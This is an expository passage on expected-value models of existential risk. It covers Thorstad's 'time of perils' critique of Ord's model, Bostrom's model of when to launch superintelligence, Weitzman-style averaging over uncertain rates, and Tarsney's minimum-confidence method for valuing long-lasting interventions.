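The basic model comes from Toby Ord. His book *The Precipice* puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or the permanent, drastic destruction of humanity's potential, but the model treats every such catastrophe as extinction. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) extends the model and credits it to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. But Adamczewski, who wrote a longer exposition of Ord's unpublished draft, commented on the paper's forum version that the model is definitely Ord's.

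Suppose that each century is worth v if humanity survives it, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving the century rises by f·r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which add up to v/r. The action is therefore worth

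f·r × v/r = f·v

Halving the present risk is worth half a century whether that risk starts at 20% or 2%, because the starting risk cancels out. When the risk is higher, the action is likely to save more lives now, but a later catastrophe is also likely to kill everyone sooner.

The case for reducing a high risk looks even weaker when the reduction is measured in percentage points. Taking 0.1 points off this century's risk is worth half a century if the risk starts at 0.2%, but only 0.005 of a century if it starts at 20%. Thorstad calls the belief in high present risk "existential risk pessimism" and argues that it tends to weaken the case for reducing the risk, contrary to what most people would expect.

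Growth in the value of later centuries makes the effect stronger. *High risk, low reward*, the later version of Thorstad's paper for *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk under several assumptions. The table shows it in multiples of the value of the present century:

| Value of the Nth century | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
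| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Proportional to N | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Proportional to N² | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Proportional to N³ | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Thorstad doubts that cubic growth will continue indefinitely. Demographers expect the population to shrink, and a civilisation would have to be unusually intent on expansion to send settlers in every direction for many centuries. In the bottom row, the growth also starts immediately. A delay would lower the figures considerably, most of all where the risk is high.

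An action might also lower the risk in later centuries, but its value will not be astronomical unless the risk becomes very low. Removing all risk for the next ten centuries adds exactly ten centuries of value. If the risk starts at 20% per century, cutting it by 10% in every century adds 0.56 centuries of value, and cutting it by 90% adds 45.

### A fall after some dangerous centuries

Let the risk stay at r for N centuries, counting this one, and then drop permanently to a lower level, ρ. Cutting this century's risk by the fraction f is then worth

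f·v·[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r·(1 − r)^(N−1)·v(1 − ρ)/ρ

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous centuries, and it is never more than f·v. The part after it is the gain from later centuries, which is the product of the extra chance of surviving this century, the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, and the value of the safe future.

With only one dangerous century, the formula simplifies to f·v·r/ρ, so the constant-risk answer is multiplied by the ratio of present to later risk. A fall from 20% to 0.01% makes the action 2,000 times as valuable. The table gives this multiple for other cases, always with a present risk of 20%:

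| Dangerous centuries (N) | Later risk of 1% a century | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 16 | 160 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 83 | 820 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 28 | 269 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 30 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the top right-hand case, a 10% cut in risk is worth as much as 200 centuries like this one. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, even the lowest later risk makes almost no difference, because humanity has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving that long.

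Thorstad concludes that the hypothesis can support an astronomical value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. To show why length matters, Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who faces the same daily risk for a year. Both can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first should spend heavily on safety, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they should enjoy the time left.

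The formula is the switching model with a fixed date of arrival, time measured in centuries, and a σ of 1. A later risk of 0.01% a century corresponds to an r₁ of about 10⁻⁶ a year. Setting σ to 1 assumes that the change to the safer rate carries no extinction risk of its own, which is natural if humanity gradually becomes wiser but a strong assumption if the change comes from AI.

In these models, a higher estimate of present risk can also make reducing that risk more valuable. The forum version advises that, within reason, people should be keener to reduce existential risk the lower they think it is, but a commenter pointed out that this fails when the time of perils is short. The factor r(1 − r)^(N−1) in the formula rises with r until r reaches 1/N. If this is the only dangerous century, someone who puts the risk at 20% should value a 10% cut twenty times as highly as someone who puts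 it at 1%. If there are twenty such centuries, the value peaks at a risk of 5% a century, and at 20% it is less than a sixth as high. Thorstad's paradox therefore depends on a long period of danger and disappears if the danger will be over within a century.

### Reasons to expect safety without AI

A fall from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold reduction in risk. Pessimists usually blame the present risk on new technology, and future technology will be more powerful, so they need to explain why the danger will not keep growing. Thorstad examines three proposed explanations.

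Carl Sagan and Ord both argue that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom, so becoming wiser could end the danger. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither writer explains why humanity should become wiser soon or how this would reduce risk so much. A united world would consider everyone who might die in a catastrophe, whereas each government now mainly considers its own citizens. But China and India each already have more than 15% of the world's population, so unity would make the problem less than seven times as important to either of them. Even for the United States, with about 4%, it would be only about 25 times as important. This argument assumes that a government's concern roughly measures how safe it makes the world, which is doubtful because a united world might also end the arms races that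 create some of the risk.

The economic argument comes from a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. One group of workers produces consumer goods, C, and another produces safety, H. Better technology makes each group more productive. The risk at any time is proportional to

C^ε × H^(−β)

where ε measures how strongly consumption raises risk and β how strongly safety lowers it. As people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they ought to move workers into safety. Aschenbrenner proves that if they do this optimally, and ε is not too large compared with β, the risk may rise for a while but then falls exponentially towards zero. Economists call a rise and fall of this kind a Kuznets curve. If the risk fell by 3% a year from today's supposed 20% a century, it would reach 0.01% a century in about 250 years.

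Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis but doubts that it describes the risks that worry pessimists most. Engineered pandemics and hostile AI come from knowledge, not from how much people consume, and Aschenbrenner's proofs would no longer apply if technology replaced consumption in the risk equation. Safety research can also be dangerous. A method for deflecting asteroids from Earth could also steer one towards it, so Ord thinks developing such methods would be a bad idea. Societies also do not allocate resources optimally, because each country would rather let others pay for safety and politicians face elections long before most of the benefits arrive.

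Thorstad, like Tarsney, suspects that the third proposal, settling other planets, would protect mainly against minor risks. Ord estimates all natural risk over the next century at one in 10,000, so removing it would lower a total risk of 20% to 19.99%. Colonies around distant stars might have years of warning before a pandemic or a hostile AI reached them, but such colonies are many millennia in the future.

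The researcher Carl Shulman replied on the forum with a longer list of protections. Cheap sensors, physical barriers and sterilisation could make pandemics containable. Local manufacturing would let an economy regrow after a disaster. Advanced technology could protect neutral countries from a nuclear winter. Shulman thinks these developments, together with aligned AI, will quite likely bring the extinction rate close to zero within a few centuries. The full list makes a stronger case than any single item because different protections deal with different threats, but Shulman doesn't estimate how much each possible technology would lower the risk.

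Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis probably false in the 2022 working paper, but later, in *High risk, low reward*, found only that the arguments for it are inconclusive.

### How probable the fall has to be

The hypothesis that risk will fall can dominate the calculation even if it is uncertain. Suppose the present risk is 20%, with a 50% chance that it falls to 0.01% after this century and a 50% chance that it never falls. Cutting the present risk is then worth about 1,000 times as much as it would be if the risk were certain to stay constant. The multiple is 21 if the chance of a fall is 1%, and 2 if the chance is one in 2,000.

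Shulman therefore objected that Thorstad's conclusion requires near certainty that civilisation will never become safe. Thorstad accepted that, on many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance of becoming safe could produce astronomical value, but gave several reasons why this might not be enough to support the case. One is that the required history is peculiar. Risk must be moderate for a long time, rise sharply, drop until it is barely noticeable, and stay there for ever. Without a specific argument for this pattern, Thorstad would give it a probability below one in a million, and perhaps below one in a billion.

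One commenter thought such confidence absurd and offered a bet at 2,000 to 1 that Thorstad would come to consider the hypothesis more likely than not within ten years. The commenter argued that the alternatives are also surprising. Humanity's long survival shows that the risk was low in the past, so anyone who believes it is high today has already accepted one sharp change. After that change, a permanently high risk is not obviously more likely than a return to safety. Others replied that risk might oscillate or wander. The commenter conceded that these possibilities could justify a lower probability, but not one in a million, since nobody has a reliable way to assign prior probabilities to the shape of all future history.

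Thorstad's point about relapses is more damaging. The risk might fall to 0.01% but return to 20% in one century out of every hundred, when someone invents a new weapon or a reckless leader comes to power. The average risk is then 0.21% a century, almost all of it from the bad centuries, and the multiple drops from 2,000 to about 95.

Another commenter thought that 0.01% was too high for the long-run risk, since it would leave humanity practically no chance of surviving for ten billion years. The commenter argued that engineers routinely make machines thousands of times safer, and that a civilisation trying to survive ought to be harder to break than an aeroplane. Another suggested that rival alien civilisations might keep the risk from ever reaching zero. Thorstad replied that in most models humanity has a real chance of lasting for ever only if the risk keeps falling exponentially or faster,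 and that people who expect this should explain what would cause it. The mathematical condition is slightly weaker. If the hazard started at today's supposed level and fell in inverse proportion to the square of the number of centuries, humanity would have a 69% chance of never going extinct. People who expect such a decline would still need to explain its cause, because it must continue through every later invention and change of government.

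When the level of risk is uncertain, multiplying the average risk by the average value of survival can greatly overstate the value of reducing the risk. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk is 20% in every century, including this one, and an even chance that it is always 0.01%. Survival is worth about five centuries in the dangerous world and 10,000 in the safe one, but the safe world has almost no risk to remove. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of a century in either world, so that is also its expected value. Using the average risk of 10% and the average value of survival, about 5,000 centuries, would give 50 centuries instead. A commenter on the forum version warned that this mistake combines the danger of one world with the long future of the other. The time of perils matters to longtermists because it puts high present risk and a long expected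 future in the same world.

### If AI ends the perils

Superintelligence could be the missing explanation for the fall in risk. It might foresee dangers that people miss, invent defences against them, or enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Thorstad sets this argument aside in both versions of the paper. In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, he says that the reply would involve conceptual and empirical questions too difficult for the space available. In the forum version, he adds that if the other arguments fail, it becomes even more important to be right about AI.

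This is a large exception. *High risk, low reward* therefore gives longtermists focused on AI very little evidence about whether the time of perils is real, though it does show how much of their case depends on one prediction about AI and how low the later risk would have to be.

AI also differs from the other proposals because it is one of the main dangers. A commenter argued that AI brings its own time of perils, because the first superintelligence will either kill everyone or not, and if it does not, a later one will struggle to do so. Space settlement would then protect against more of the remaining risk. Another commenter was less hopeful, because the AI would have to keep good human values for several million years and coordinate with AIs in distant colonies that might have different values. This objection concerns how long values and institutions can be locked in.

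If the time of perils is short, most of the benefit of reducing risk comes from making AI's arrival safer rather than the years before it. Ord puts existential risk over the next century at 10% from AI and 8.6% from all other human-made threats, including engineered pandemics. Spread evenly over the century, the 8.6% is a rate of about 0.0009 a year. If AI arrives at the baseline rate of 0.1 a year and immediately ends all other dangers, those threats have only a 0.9% chance of destroying humanity first. If Ord's 10% is the risk of the arrival itself, reducing it by a tenth does about eleven times as much for humanity's chance of reaching safety as reducing all the other risks by a tenth.

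The centuries after the transition must also be good for the fall in risk to add value. Thorstad's model gives every surviving century a positive value, but an AI could end the risk of extinction by keeping people alive under a permanent tyranny, and the lower risk would then make a bad future last longer.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* uses the phrase "time of perils" differently, to mean a period of extra deaths from engineered pandemics. Clancy infers these deaths from forecasts of how likely such pandemics are by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The period lasts only until Clancy's epistemic regime ends, and Clancy does not claim that the world is safe after that. Clancy's alternative inputs depend heavily on who is forecasting. The median probability of a dramatic transformation of the economy was 25% among AI experts and 2.75% among superforecasters, people with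 outstanding records at predicting events. Both are far below what most recent forecasts of AI imply.

### Living with a risk or passing through one

Aschenbrenner's work draws attention to how the speed of progress affects survival. The effect depends on whether danger comes from spending time in a state or from making a transition. Suppose humanity must spend 200 years with technologies that carry a 20% risk of extinction per century, which gives it a 64% chance of surviving. If it develops twice as fast and spends only 100 years at that stage, the chance rises to 80%. But suppose the danger comes from the inventions themselves, each of which carries a one-time risk, and the chance of surviving them all is 64%. Developing twice as fast leaves that chance unchanged, because humanity takes the same risks in half the time.

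The switching model represents the risk of living in the present state with r₀, and this risk adds up for as long as that state lasts. The model represents the risk from the arrival of AI with σ, and waiting reduces this risk only if people use the time to make the arrival safer.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises a 2021 model by Binder that balances the two. Let h be the yearly rate of extinction from causes other than AI, and let p be the chance that launching superintelligence would kill everyone. Humanity survives a launch in year t with probability

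e^(−ht) × (1 − p)

where p falls as safety research progresses. Waiting another year costs a fraction h of this probability and raises the chance of a safe launch. The best time to launch is when the proportional gain in that chance has fallen to h.

For example, suppose p starts at 20% and falls by 5% of its current level each year. If other causes pose a risk of 20% a century, humanity should launch after about 31 years, when p is 4.3%. If they pose a risk of only 1% a century, it should wait about 92 years, until p is 0.2%. People who believe the world is dangerous without AI therefore have a reason to accept a riskier launch, provided that AI would remove the other dangers.

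### When an individual's death rate changes

Bostrom applies the same reasoning to people alive today. The aim is to maximise their remaining years of life, and future generations do not count. On this measure the background danger is much greater, because ageing and disease will kill nearly everyone now living within a century even if humanity survives.

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A launch with a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

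(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. In general, let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life. The launch is worthwhile if

x < 1 − (q₀·m₁)/(q₁·m₀)

This condition is equivalent to the switching model's condition for arrival to raise the value of an intervention, r₁ < σ·r₀·v₁/v₀. Here a person's life is what persists, the share carried through is 1 − x, and death rates replace the nullifying rates. Nothing has to be subtracted from the survivors, because a dead person would not otherwise come back.

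The 97% threshold for acceptable risk depends heavily on the assumed death rate after arrival. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, the threshold would be 33%. It also depends on weighting all future years equally. With constant death rates and a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 1.8 times as much as one of 40 years, and the threshold falls to 44%.

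Comparing an immediate launch with no launch also leaves out the option of waiting. With a background death rate of one in 40 a year and safety research that cuts the risk by 5% a year, launching immediately is best if the initial risk is below about a third. If the initial risk is 50%, it is best to wait eight or nine years. In Bostrom's own tables, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and safety research is slow. The best delay is shorter when research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

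A more detailed version of the model separates the time until AGI becomes available from any pause before its full deployment. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up greatly once researchers can study the finished system, then to slow down as they solve the easier problems. In many cases, the best policy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years. Testing the system improves this policy further, because developers can launch earlier if it repeatedly passes and later if it fails.

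Bostrom also lets the death rate change between when AGI becomes available and when it is deployed, a period that corresponds to the turbulent phase in the switching model. If new weapons or a war doubled the death rate during this pause, the best pause would be modestly shorter. If medicine lowered the rate to one in 1,400 before launch, the best pause would be longer, but not dramatically so at a 3% discount rate. At a 1.5% discount rate, it would sometimes be best to wait a long time for the risk to become very low.

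Bostrom's calculation counts ordinary deaths against delay, but these deaths do not end humanity, and the paper leaves the interests of future generations for later work. The results therefore do not settle when humanity as a whole should launch superintelligence. In the example with the same 5% rate of safety progress and a starting risk of 20%, existing people do best with an immediate launch, while humanity's chance of survival is highest after a wait of 31 or 92 years. In both calculations, a rate changes when AI arrives, but the results differ because the first measures the persistence of existing people's lives and the second measures the persistence of humanity.

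### How far the assumed curve decides the answer

Estimates of extinction risk usually stop at 2100, but the models need estimates for many centuries after that. The same estimate for this century is compatible with very different long-term risks. Suppose the risk is 20% for the first hundred years. If the risk never changes, the chance of extinction within a thousand years is 89%. If the hazard halves every century, it is 36%. If the risk falls to 0.01% after the first century, it is 20%.

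In 2026 Sepulveda-Jimenez compared the probability of an unrecoverable collapse of human civilisation within a thousand years under three such structures. The first is a time-of-perils model. The second is a Markov chain, in which civilisation moves between stages at random and several competing risks could end it. In the third, the hazard depends on how technological capabilities and the quality of governance develop.

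Sepulveda-Jimenez started with correlated probability distributions for all the rates, so that a world with one high rate would tend to have others. Humanity's past survival limits estimates of the natural extinction rate, the only rate that data could identify. Sepulveda-Jimenez then updated the distributions on forecasts of extinction by 2100 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and checked how much the results changed without each group of forecasters.

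The median chance of collapse ranged from about 1% in a "post-alignment" case to about 49% in a version of the model based on technology and governance. The difference between model structures was larger than the uncertainty within any one of them. Sepulveda-Jimenez attributes almost all of the difference to the choice of structure, and concludes that any single figure for long-run existential risk mainly reflects the modeller's prior assumptions. But if the post-alignment case assumes success with AI, part of the gap comes from that assumption rather than from the model's structure.

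Risks of 1% and 49% over the thousand years correspond to constant yearly rates of about 10⁻⁵ and 7×10⁻⁴. If the value of a persistent difference is inversely proportional to the rate, moving between these rates changes that value by a factor of about 67. Under Tarsney's inverse-quartic rule, the factor would be about 20 million.

The forecasts were about extinction, while the models predicted unrecoverable collapse, which might happen without everyone dying. Sepulveda-Jimenez added a parameter for the relation between the two, but updating on the forecasts barely changed its distribution. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* explains why this is common for events that have never happened. Evidence changes the relative probability of two theories only if they assign it different probabilities, and theories about an unprecedented catastrophe often make nearly identical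 predictions about everything observed so far.

If two theories differ only in what happens after AI arrives, nothing observed before then can favour either. With later extinction rates of 20% a century under one theory and 0.01% under the other, a full century of survival after AI arrives would multiply the odds of the safer theory relative to the other by only 1.25.

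## Testing how far the answer moves with the assumed rates

Nothing observed before transformative AI arrives can settle r₁, the rate of nullifying events afterwards, so a total calculated from a single value of r₁ mostly reflects the analyst's choice of that value. A sensitivity analysis shows how much the total depends on such choices. Tarsney lists a more systematic sensitivity analysis among the improvements the constant-rate model still needs. For the switching model, an analyst can do most of this analysis by hand in five steps, starting from the baseline reform (r₀ = 0.02, λ = 0.1, σ = 0.01, and both annual values equal to 1).

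### Vary one input at a time

The first step is to vary each input across the range that informed people might defend while holding the others fixed. This requires a central value for r₁. The table uses 10⁻⁵, which is halfway between 0.1 and 10⁻⁹ on a logarithmic scale. With that value, the total is 842.

| Input | Range | Total value | Largest total ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate after arrival (r₁) | 0.1 to 10⁻⁹ | 8.4 to 8.3 million | 990,000 |
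| Value per year after arrival (v₁) | 0.1 to 100 | 92 to 83,000 | 910 |
| Share carried through (σ) | 0.0001 to 0.1 | 17 to 8,300 | 500 |
| Rate before arrival (r₀) | 0.1 to 0.005 | 505 to 962 | 1.9 |
| Arrival rate (λ) | 0.02 to 0.9 | 525 to 979 | 1.9 |

The value after arrival is proportional to σ·v₁/r₁, so a tenfold error in any of these three inputs changes it by a factor of ten. r₁ comes first only because its plausible values span eight orders of magnitude, while those of σ and v₁ span three.

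The ranking also depends on the central values. If r₁ is 0.1 instead of 10⁻⁵, the arrival rate matters far more than σ, and varying σ across its whole range changes the total by only 10%. The exercise is therefore worth repeating at both ends of the range for r₁.

### Average the value, not the rate

The second step replaces the single r₁ with a probability distribution. Someone who has no idea of the right order of magnitude might use a log-uniform distribution, which gives every tenfold range the same probability. Between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹ there are eight such ranges, and the average duration after arrival is

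E[1/r₁] = (10⁹ − 10) / ln(10⁸) ≈ 5.4×10⁷ years

This is about 540 times the duration at the median rate. There are three tempting ways to turn the distribution into a total, and they disagree enormously:

| Method | Rate used | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Average the rate, then calculate the value | 0.0054 | 9.9 |
| Take the median rate, then calculate the value | 10⁻⁵ | 842 |
| Calculate the value at every rate, then average | none | 452,000 |

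Only the last is an expected value. The others are wrong because lowering the rate lengthens the duration by more than raising it shortens it. At 1% a year, a difference lasts a century on average. Halving the rate adds 100 years, but doubling it removes only 50, so even balanced uncertainty about the rate raises the average duration.

Most of the 452,000 comes from the lowest rates in the distribution. The true rate has a one in eight chance of lying between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸, but that range supplies 90% of the value after arrival. The next tenfold range supplies about 9%, the one after that 0.9%, and so on. The total therefore depends far more on the lower limit than on anything else about the distribution. Changing that limit from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would raise the total to about 330 million, over 700 times as much, and nobody has evidence that distinguishes between those two rates. Raising the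 upper limit from 0.1 to 1 would lower the total by 11%.

Climate economists have met the same difficulty. In a paper on damage from global warming, Weitzman shows that the expected total harm can become very large if there is even an infinitesimal probability that people discount future welfare at a rate near zero.

A distribution with only two possible rates is easier to argue about. If r₁ is 0.01 with a probability of 99% and 10⁻⁸ with a probability of 1%, the expected value is about 8,340, and all but 9 of it comes from the stable world, where the rate is 10⁻⁸. The estimate is now roughly proportional to the probability of the stable world. If that probability is 0.1%, the reform is worth 842. At a probability of one in 91,000, the stable world would still supply half of the total.

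### Why an unknown rate falls with time

As Tarsney explains in a footnote, uncertainty about a constant rate has the same effect on the expected survival curve as a rate that declines. A long period without a nullifying event is much more likely if the rate is low. So the longer a difference has lasted without one, the more probable the low rates become, and the lower the chance that the difference ends in the following year.

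If rate rⱼ has probability pⱼ, the effective rate t years after arrival is

R(t) = Σ pⱼ·rⱼ·e^(−rⱼt) / Σ pⱼ·e^(−rⱼt)

In the two-branch example, R falls from 0.0099 at the start to 0.004 after 500 years, 4.5×10⁻⁵ after 1,000 and about 1.2×10⁻⁸ after 2,000. R falls even though no society becomes safer, because nearly all differences in the unstable world have ended by then, so a difference that still exists is almost certainly in the stable one.

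The economist Martin Weitzman derived this result for interest rates in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). He considers an investment that pays off centuries from now, when nobody knows what the return on capital will be. At an interest rate of r, a dollar paid in year t is worth e^(−rt) dollars today, which has the same form as the survival curve. Weitzman argues for averaging these discount factors over the possible rates, rather than averaging the rates themselves. The effective rate then falls at a speed equal to the variance of the possible rates, with each rate weighted by how much its scenario still contributes to the average. It approaches the lowest rate that has any probability.

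One of Weitzman's thought experiments closely resembles the switching model. In it, the interest rate is known until a date T and afterwards takes one of several constant values. The effective rate stays level until T and then declines continuously. The value of anything that happens after T is already discounted by the factor e^(−rT), which may be tiny, but it declines very slowly from then on. In the switching model, the corresponding factor is the probability that the difference is intact when AI arrives, multiplied by σ.

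Economists argued for years about whether Weitzman had averaged the right quantity. Christian Gollier pointed out that one could instead average the factors by which today's cost would have grown by year t if invested elsewhere. The effective rate then rises over time towards the highest possible value. For equally likely rates of 1% and 5% over 200 years, Weitzman's method gives about 1.3% and Gollier's about 4.7%. In *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, Gollier and Weitzman (2009) resolved the dispute by showing that the two methods give the same rate if people plan their consumption optimally and the probabilities are adjusted for how much an extra dollar is worth in each scenario. That rate declines over time towards the lowest possible value.

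The puzzle does not arise for nullifying events, because e^(−rt) is then the probability that an effect survives to time t. Averaging that probability over the possible rates follows from the rules of probability and requires no theory of saving.

A recent dispute about AI agents shows how easily people mistake this kind of averaging for a real decline. Toby Ord observed in 2025 that agents' success on tasks of different lengths fits a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Later analyses fitted more flexible curves and found that the failure rate seemed to fall as a task went on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that pooled data from different tasks cannot establish this. If each task has its own constant failure rate, the agents fail the hard tasks early, and the pooled rate falls even though no individual rate does. Repeated runs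 of the same task can show which explanation is right, but we can't test the effects of interventions this way because history after AI arrives will happen only once.

An analyst who has already put a distribution on r₁ should therefore add a declining hazard curve only for a separate reason, such as institutions that strengthen themselves. Using the curve to represent uncertainty about r₁ would count that uncertainty twice.

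### Let σ and r₁ vary together

In the third step, each branch has its own σ, because σ and r₁ may not be independent. A regime that can enforce its rules for a hundred million years could presumably also abolish any earlier law it disliked.

If σ is 0.0001 in the stable branch and 0.01 in the other, the value after arrival is

(0.1/0.12) × [0.99 × 0.01 × 100 + 0.01 × 0.0001 × 10⁸] ≈ 84

The value after arrival was about 8,330 when σ was 0.01 in both branches. The relation could also run the other way. Whoever founds a permanent order might copy an existing constitution into it. If that makes σ 0.5 in the stable branch, the value is about 417,000. Between the two opposite cases, the average σ changes only from 0.0099 to 0.0149 but the value changes by a factor of about 5,000, so an estimate of the average σ is almost useless by itself.

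With continuous distributions, the effect of correlation depends on how uncertain both inputs are. Let the logarithms of σ and r₁ follow a joint normal distribution with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation ρ. Compared with independent inputs, the correlation multiplies the expected value after arrival by

e^(−ρ·s₁·s₂)

If the standard deviation is one order of magnitude for σ and two for r₁, a correlation of 0.5 divides the value by 200, and −0.5 multiplies it by 200. Many simulations draw every input independently by default, which sets the correlation ρ to zero without anyone having judged that zero is correct.

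### Limit the horizon

The fourth step sets a date after which the calculation counts nothing. With a limit of H years after arrival, the average duration 1/r₁ becomes

(1 − e^(−r₁H)) / r₁

When r₁ is far below 1/H, this is almost exactly H. A limit of a million years therefore makes rates of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹² practically equivalent. The table gives total values under different limits:

| Limit after arrival | r₁ = 10⁻⁹ | Log-uniform r₁ | Two branches (99% and 1%) |
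|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 17 | 15 | 9.2 |
| 1 million years | 8,300 | 3,320 | 92 |
| 500 million years | 3.3 million | 305,000 | 8,290 |
| None | 8.3 million | 452,000 | 8,340 |

The limit also makes the total less sensitive to the distribution's lowest rates. Without a limit, extending the log-uniform distribution down to 10⁻¹² multiplied the total by more than 700. With a limit of a million years, the same change raises it by 41%, from 3,320 to 4,690.

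A report should make clear whether a time limit is a factual claim, for instance that the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable, or a decision not to rely on claims about what happens after a million years. The factual claim belongs in any estimate, but the decision is harder to defend as part of an expected value, because benefits in year 1,000,001 would be as real as those of the year before.

People who think that some disruption is always possible can add a minimum rate instead. Adding 10⁻⁶ to every r₁ in the log-uniform distribution gives a total of 3,130, close to the result with a limit of a million years. An advantage of the minimum rate is that others can dispute it with evidence about which events would cancel a difference even in the most stable society.

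### Add growth

The last step lets the annual value of the difference grow after arrival. Suppose it is 1 + (t/1,000)³ after t years, so that it doubles in the first thousand years and then grows with the cube of time, as it does in Tarsney's model of space settlement. The average total after arrival, for each unit that survived, changes from 1/r₁ to

1/r₁ + 6/(10⁹·r₁⁴)

| Rate after arrival (r₁) | Total with constant annual value | Total with cubic growth |
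|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 10⁻³ | 17 | 67 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 92 | 500,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 842 | 5 billion |

Over these three orders of magnitude, growth widens the swing from a factor of 92 to one of more than 500 million. It also makes the result sensitive to much smaller probabilities. If annual value is constant, an 11% chance that r₁ is ten times lower than expected doubles the value after arrival. Under the inverse-quartic rule, a one-in-10,000 chance is enough to double it.

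The horizon also matters more. When the rate is very low, the value up to a limit of H years is proportional to H⁴, so raising the limit from one million years to ten million multiplies the value by 10,000. Settlers would run out of nearby stars long before then, so an analyst who includes growth should model where it slows down before refining anything else about the distant future.

### Tarsney's minimum levels of confidence

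Tarsney avoided full probability distributions because the result would depend so heavily on their tails, which somebody would have to invent. The alternative is to set a minimum level of confidence. For each important input, Tarsney chooses a value favourable to longtermism and a probability so low that anyone who gave such values less would be overconfident. The choices are:

- at least one chance in a thousand that civilisation eventually settles the stars
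- if it does, at least one in a thousand that nullifying events come at a rate of 10⁻⁶ a year or less
- at least one in a hundred that settlement proceeds at 80% of the speed of light or faster
- at least one in a million that settlers use the energy of whole stars to run simulated minds.

All the remaining probability goes to a civilisation that stays on Earth with a rate of 10⁻³. The calculation then gives a minimum value for the million-dollar survival grant, in units of the health grant:

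| Favourable possibilities included | Joint probability | Minimum value |
|---|---|---|
| Space settlement only | 10⁻³ | 1.23×10⁻⁵ |
| Settlement, high speed | 10⁻⁵ | 1.38×10⁻⁵ |
| Settlement, low rate | 10⁻⁶ | 47.4 |
| Settlement, simulated minds | 10⁻⁹ | 1,110 |
| Settlement, low rate, simulated minds | 10⁻¹² | 1.58×10¹¹ |
| All four | 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.6×10¹¹ |

The figure of 47.4 is the survival grant's value at a rate of 10⁻⁶ with space settlement, 4.74×10⁷, multiplied by a one in a million chance of that outcome. The low rate alone makes the survival grant better than the health grant if its probability given settlement exceeds about one in 47,000.

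An anonymous reviewer told Tarsney that the probabilities of high speed and of simulated minds might be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident, because both seem technically feasible and future people would have understandable reasons to want them, but concedes that the minimum levels are partly subjective. The reviewer's doubts do not affect the 47.4 figure, which relies on neither possibility.

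The method suits the switching model. Someone who gives at least one chance in a thousand to a world where r₁ is at most 10⁻⁶ and σ is at least 0.01 can conclude that the baseline reform is worth at least 16.7, twice its value before arrival. This holds whatever the rest of the distribution, provided that the reform does no harm on average in the other worlds. But the minimum probability has to be for both conditions together. Tarsney multiplies separate probabilities, which is safe if the favourable possibilities are independent or tend to occur together. That may not be true here, because the surviving share may be small in exactly the worlds that last.

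### The charge of biased uncertainty

Friedman and colleagues attack the method over the proviso about harm. They accuse Tarsney of a "biased incorporation of uncertainty", because the minimum levels include enormous good futures but not equally enormous bad ones. Tarsney does state in a footnote that the method must assume a settled star's expected value is not negative whenever the star is worth less than it would be with simulated minds.

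The critics think this needs an argument, because settlers might take factory farming to every planet or run simulated minds that suffer. In their example, an ordinary settled star is worth 10⁴ a year and a star full of suffering minds is worth −10²⁰. The suffering then outweighs the ordinary settlements if it is more than 10⁻¹⁶ times as probable. (They give 10⁻¹⁴, but their inputs yield 10⁻¹⁶.) It is hard to be confident that the relative probability is below 10⁻¹⁶.

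Even so, they don't believe the omission changes Tarsney's conclusion. They think the good futures may well outweigh the bad ones. The possibility of terrible futures could also strengthen the case for longtermist work to prevent them.

The charge is more serious for a reform that may persist through the arrival of AI, because the harmful outcomes can include the reform itself. If the 1% stable branch is split into a 0.6% chance that the surviving reform does good and a 0.4% chance that it does equal harm, the reform's expected value drops from 8,340 to about 1,680. If the two probabilities are swapped, it is about −1,660. Moving 0.2 percentage points of probability from good to harm reverses the sign of the estimate, so an analyst who includes a very stable branch should also estimate how likely the surviving effect is to be bad.

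### When a tiny probability carries the result

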